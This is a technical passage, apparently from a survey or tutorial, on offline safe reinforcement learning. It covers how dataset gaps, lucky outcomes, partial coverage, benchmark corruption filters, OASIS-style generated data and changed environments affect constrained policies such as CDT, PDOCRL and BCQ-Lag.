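A dataset can be inadequate in several ways, and adding labels or recordings doesn't always fix the problem. Suppose a warehouse robot earns reward for fast deliveries and incurs a cost of 1 each time it passes too close to a person. The cost limit is 10 per shift, and the company has recordings of 1,000 shifts.

| Problem | Example | Would better labels help? | Would more data help? |
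|---|---|---|---|
| Too few safe trajectories | Only 8 shifts have a cost of 10 or less | Very little | Yes, if the new shifts are safe |
| Too few near the limit | Half the shifts cost 0 and the rest cost over 50 | Partly | Yes, if the new shifts fall in the gap |
| No unsafe examples | Careful operators kept every cost at 0 | Yes, if they record how close the robot came | Only if it includes violations |
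| Actions that lead outside the data | The robot drifts into a corner that no recording enters | No | Yes, if it shows how to get out |
| A changed environment | A new polished floor doubles the stopping distance | No | Only if it comes from the new floor |

A shortage of safe trajectories is the reason for TREBI's coverage condition, and it explains some of the cases in which Haroon and Fleming's program did not issue a certificate. Labels can identify the eight safe shifts but can't provide more safe examples.

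When the gap in the data is near the cost limit, planners such as B2R and SDGD can still use the zero-cost shifts as examples for a limit of 10. But those shifts may be slow, and relabelling them doesn't provide examples of faster delivery at a cost of 8. CDT has to generalise to cost targets in the gap, much as it does for targets beyond the data.

If every recorded cost is 0, a network trained to predict cost will predict 0 for everything, including a collision. Behaviour cloning doesn't require a learned boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, so it can still work well on such data while the robot stays close to what the operators did.

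### When a planner delivers what the user requests

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a planner conditioned on return, such as the decision transformer, achieves the return a user requests. With unlimited data and a perfectly trained model, they need three conditions:

- From every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded episodes have exactly the requested return.
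- Each action has its usual outcome with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The starting state can still be random.
- After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the request.

Under these conditions,

requested return − average actual return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · T²,

where T is the length of an episode. The bound that Bai and colleagues prove for CDT has the same form, with a pair of reward and cost in place of the return. If outcomes are never random, ε is 0 and the planner achieves any return that the data contain from every start. To get the best policy, the user must also know the highest achievable return.

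Rare requests are risky because they make the ratio ε/α large. If one episode in 100 reaches the requested return, and one action in 100 has an unusual outcome, every episode that reached that return may have done so by luck. Wachi and colleagues relax the condition on randomness for CDT by allowing small deviations from the usual reward and cost, which suits costs that vary continuously.

Limited data add another error, which is proportional to C/α. C is the largest ratio, across states, of how often the policy visits a state to how often it appears in the recordings, so the error grows when the policy's actions lead to states that are rare in the recordings. The error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes 16 times as many recordings. Brandfonbrener and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible.

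The share α can be tiny even when safe steps are common. Suppose the recorded policy commits a violation on 1 per cent of steps, independently, in episodes of 1,000 steps. Safe steps then make up 99 per cent of the data.

| Cost limit | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes within the limit | 58% | 7% | 0.3% | 0.004% |

Only about one episode in 23,000 would be free of violations. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct an example in which the number of episodes needed grows as 10^(T/2), where T is the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is ten billion episodes, even though the environment is deterministic. Q-learning avoids this problem because it can learn from individual steps.

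They also show that planners conditioned on return can't, in general, combine parts of different recordings, even with unlimited data. The same problem arises with costs. Suppose a route has two hazards. One recording avoids the first and hits the second, and another does the reverse, so each has a total cost of 1. Joining the safe halves would give a cost of 0, but no recording has that label. If the user requests a cost of 1 and the planner avoids the first hazard, it still has an allowance of 1 at the midpoint. Only the recording that hits the second hazard has a cost-to-go of 1 there, so the planner copies it and hits that hazard.

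In one experiment, a simulated point had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of negative reward, and the data came from a random walk. Almost none of the recorded trajectories had a positive total reward, and the planners conditioned on return never achieved one. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, though not as well as the best Q-learning method. On a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, the decision transformer outperformed the Q-learning methods, so neither approach is always better when data are scarce.

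### Lucky outcomes with a safe label

Randomness is especially harmful when a risky action can earn a safe label by luck. Suppose the warehouse robot can take two routes, and each makes up half of the recordings. The long route always passes one worker too closely, at a cost of 1. The short route goes through a swing door. Four times in five, nobody is behind the door and the cost is 0. Otherwise the robot hits someone, at a cost of 20. The short route's average cost is therefore 4, above the limit of 2.

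With unlimited data, a planner conditioned on a label takes each action with probability

(the action's share of the recordings) × P(label given the action) / P(label).

| Request | Chance of taking the short route | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| None, cloning everything | 50% | 2.5 |
| A cost within the limit | 44% | 2.3 |
| A cost of exactly 1 | 0% | 1 |
| A cost of exactly 0 | 100% | 4 |

The strictest request, a cost of 0, leads to the highest cost because only the short route ever has a cost of 0. Cloning only the safe episodes has the same result as requesting a cost within the limit, so the cloned policy exceeds the limit even though every episode it imitates is safe. If the short route also earns more reward, requesting that reward at a cost within the limit selects the door every time. Ten times as many recordings would not change any of these percentages.

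A different label does help. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) studies the same problem with rewards and proves that such planners can reliably achieve only outcomes that don't depend on luck. Its method, ESPER, replaces each trajectory's return with the average return of a group of similar trajectories. A network forms the groups, and training penalizes it when a trajectory's group helps predict the environment's random outcomes. Lucky and unlucky trips through the door should therefore end up in the same group. If the method worked the same way for costs, every such trip would get a label of 4, and a request for a cost of at most 2 would exclude the door.

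ESPER raised average reward, scaled so that 1 is the best possible, from −0.02 to 1.0 in a gambling task, from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four against an unpredictable opponent, and from 0.57 to 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. These tasks have no separate safety costs.

Sometimes no request avoids the problem. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, translated into safety labels, one action is safe 90 per cent of the time but makes up only 10 per cent of the recordings. The other is safe 10 per cent of the time and makes up the rest. Both contribute the same number of safe episodes, so a planner asked for safety picks each half the time. It is safe in 50 per cent of episodes, although always taking the better action would make it safe in 90 per cent. The user cannot make a better request because the one-bit label only distinguishes safe from unsafe.

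Methods that estimate average future cost include unlucky outcomes in that average. In small problems with a known best policy, Brahmanage and Kumar found that BCRL matched that policy when actions had fixed outcomes but could be slightly too cautious when outcomes were random.

DSRL is only a limited test of this kind of luck. Liu and colleagues describe its velocity tasks and the BulletSafetyGym tasks as largely deterministic. In the goal tasks, lucky episodes come from random starting layouts. Brandfonbrener and colleagues' theory applies to such randomness only if the data cover the requested outcome from each start.

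### Covering the best safe policy

Another body of theory asks how well the data must cover single pairs of state and action. The usual measure is

C = max over (s, a) of [policy's share of time at (s, a)] / [data's share at (s, a)].

For example, if the policy spends 10 per cent of its time on a state-action pair that makes up 0.5 per cent of the data, C is at least 20.

Some algorithms need a small C for every policy they might consider, which is called full coverage. Partial coverage requires it only for the best policy. Ordinary offline reinforcement learning can work with partial coverage by estimating future reward pessimistically. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) explains why a safety constraint makes this harder. An algorithm that adjusts a multiplier λ must estimate the cost of each intermediate policy, and the data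 may not cover those policies.

*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that, by Ko and colleagues' account, needs full coverage. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) needs only partial coverage and is efficient to compute, but it assumes that the environment has a simple linear structure. Ko and colleagues drop the linear structure. With high probability, their algorithm, PDOCRL, falls short of the best safe policy's reward, and violates the constraint, by at most about

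C · √(log(size of the model classes) / n),

where n is the number of recorded steps. If C doubles, the algorithm needs four times as much data for the same guarantee.

The proof needs strong assumptions. Some policy must satisfy the constraint by a margin, the user must know an upper bound on C, and the model must be able to represent the future reward and cost of every policy considered. The data must also cover the best safe policy. Ko and colleagues can guarantee results close to those of any policy the data cover only when there is no safety constraint. A company whose recordings show only good, cautious driving therefore gets no guarantee from this theorem if the best safe policy drives differently.

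On the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks, PDOCRL had an average normalized cost of 0.30 and met the cost limit on all eight, while BC-Safe met it on six and CDT on five. PDOCRL's average reward was only 0.30, against 0.52 for BC-Safe, and its reward was 0.10 or less on four tasks. The experiment used the full DSRL datasets, which contain a wide range of behaviour, so it doesn't test how well the algorithm works when coverage is poor.

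Ko and colleagues also identify a weakness in methods such as COptiDICE that learn weights for the recordings and then clone the weighted recordings. They construct a case in which this cloning gives the best policy with unlimited data but often gives a worse one with a finite sample. PDOCRL learns the policy directly. When they derived the policy from learned weights in a separate step instead, the algorithm exceeded the limit on five of the eight tasks.

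### DSRL with missing and false data

The DSRL benchmark includes three filters that make its datasets worse in controlled ways. Liu and colleagues graph the results as averages over groups of tasks but don't give exact values.

The density filter reduces the number of trajectories. Most methods had lower costs when trained on more data. BCQ-Lag and CPQ were especially sensitive to the amount of data, while CDT performed well with sparse data. B2R violated constraints when few safe trajectories were left, which suggests that planners trained only on safe episodes may be more fragile.

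The noise filter relabels 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the high-cost trajectories with a total cost below the limit and a higher total reward, so dangerous episodes look like the best in the dataset. Several methods performed much worse with this noise. In SafetyGymnasium, CPQ lost much of its reward and its cost rose. The false labels are more misleading than those in CDT's original robustness test, which changed only the costs.

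A third filter removes trajectories from one region of the cost-reward plot. Removing the high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half leaves a "tempting" dataset, in which high reward nearly always comes with high cost. Removing them from the high-cost half instead leaves a low-reward dataset. In BulletSafetyGym, policies trained on the tempting data usually had high reward and high cost, while training on the low-reward data tended to make policies safer.

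Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024) give exact scores for tempting data in a later paper, *OASIS*. They built their own tempting datasets from the same recordings and trained several of the same methods on them at a limit of 20. Wachi and colleagues tested these methods on the full data at the same limit. The table compares normalized costs on three tasks that appear in both papers.

| Method | Car circling, full | Car circling, tempting | Drone circling, full | Drone circling, tempting | Drone running, full | Drone running, tempting |
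|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 0.98 | 2.39 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 0.34 | 7.56 |
| BCQ-Lag | 2.17 | 3.25 | 1.92 | 3.90 | 3.91 | 5.19 |
| BEAR-Lag | 2.74 | 2.89 | 3.58 | 4.03 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| CPQ | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 3.16 | 0.00 | 2.29 |
| COptiDICE | 1.85 | 3.56 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 3.48 | 3.87 |

Cost was higher with the tempting data in 13 of the 15 comparisons. The largest increase was for CDT in drone running, from about 7 violations per episode to about 151. The two papers used separate training runs, and results varied widely between seeds, so small differences mean little. Still, CDT clearly isn't robust to losing the most useful trajectories, even though it is robust to having fewer of them overall.

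### Generating the missing data

Yao and colleagues designed OASIS for such unbalanced datasets. Many offline methods keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, so it becomes unsafe or too cautious if most of the recordings are. Giving more weight to good trajectories worked when the data had broad coverage, but not with a tempting dataset, because reweighting can't add missing trajectories.

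OASIS instead generates a new dataset with a diffusion model conditioned on cost and reward:

1. Take a state from the recordings as a starting point.
2. Generate the states that follow it, 32 in all, with the wanted total cost and reward as the condition. Classifier-free guidance strengthens the condition.
3. Use a second network to infer the action between each pair of neighbouring states.
4. Use two more networks to label each step with a reward and a cost.

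BCQ-Lag then learns a policy from the generated steps, so the diffusion model supplies training data and isn't needed when the robot acts. These are the results on the tempting datasets, at a limit of 20.

| Task | Cost, original data | Cost, OASIS | Reward, original data | Reward, OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball running | 1.96 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Car running | 2.31 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
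| Drone running | 5.19 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| Ball circling | 2.62 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Car circling | 3.25 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Drone circling | 3.90 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

BCQ-Lag exceeded the limit on every task when trained on the original data and on none when trained on the generated data. With the generated data, it lost little reward in ball and car circling but most of its reward in drone running. Among the other methods, FISOR came closest, meeting the limit on five tasks, but it earned much less reward in ball and car circling. In ball circling, a generated dataset less than 2 per cent the size of the original was enough to train a good policy.

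The benefit seems to come from conditioning on cost and reward rather than from the extra data. When Yao and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a simpler generator that largely ignored the requested cost and reward, the policy met the cost limit only in car running. Their comparison doesn't include BC-Safe, which clones only safe trajectories. The tempting datasets still contain some of these, so BC-Safe would have shown whether generating new ones is worth the effort. Training the generator took about four hours per experiment, on top of 1.5 hours for the policy.

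Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy's discounted cost can exceed the limit. It equals the total of several modelling errors multiplied by

2 · c_max / (1 − γ),

where c_max is the largest cost of one step. With c_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 200, so a total error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10. The proof assumes that some request makes the generator produce nearly the same states as the best safe policy would visit. If the recordings contain nothing like that policy's behaviour, there is little reason to expect such a request to exist.

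Generated data can add new combinations of recorded behaviour. In the example with two hazards, a generator might join the two good halves into a trajectory with a cost of 0, which CDT couldn't do. But generated data can't add information about a hazard that the recordings never show, because all of OASIS's networks learn from those recordings. Suppose one aisle of the warehouse has a low beam that no recorded robot went near. If the generator produces a path through that aisle, the cost network is likely to label it 0, since it has no example of a collision with a beam. The policy would then learn from a path wrongly labelled as safe. Information about the beam has to come from another source, such as a new recording, an accurate simulator or a person who knows the building.

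### Changed environments

A change in the environment can make a correct label false. A robot moving at 2 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If a polished floor halves its braking power, it needs 2 metres. On the original floor, a state 1.5 metres from a person was safe, and FISOR would have been right to label it so. On the polished floor, the robot can't stop in time. The definition of a violation hasn't changed, so checking the old labels again wouldn't reveal the problem.

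DSRL tests CDT, B2R, SDGD and FISOR in the same simulated tasks that produced their training data, so their scores don't measure the risk that the environment changes after the data is collected. Liu and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks could include real-world factors such as environmental changes. Customers and competing bids may have changed between the collection of TREBI's training data and its live trial at Meituan, but the trial didn't separate the effect of such changes from other causes of missed targets.

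Cao and colleagues' robot-arm tests provide more direct evidence about new hazards. Their offline policy violated the constraints in at least half of the tests with unfamiliar obstacles. ASAP's plans avoided new obstacles, but only because a person or a sensor supplied the obstacles' positions.

Wachi and colleagues' search for better targets could in principle be repeated after the environment changes, because it measures the policy's actual cost. The search would need a pair of targets that is safe in the new environment, and a pair that was safe on the old floor may not be safe on the new one. A barrier function is simpler to correct because the user only has to enter the new braking rate, whereas FISOR would need recordings of robots braking on the new floor.
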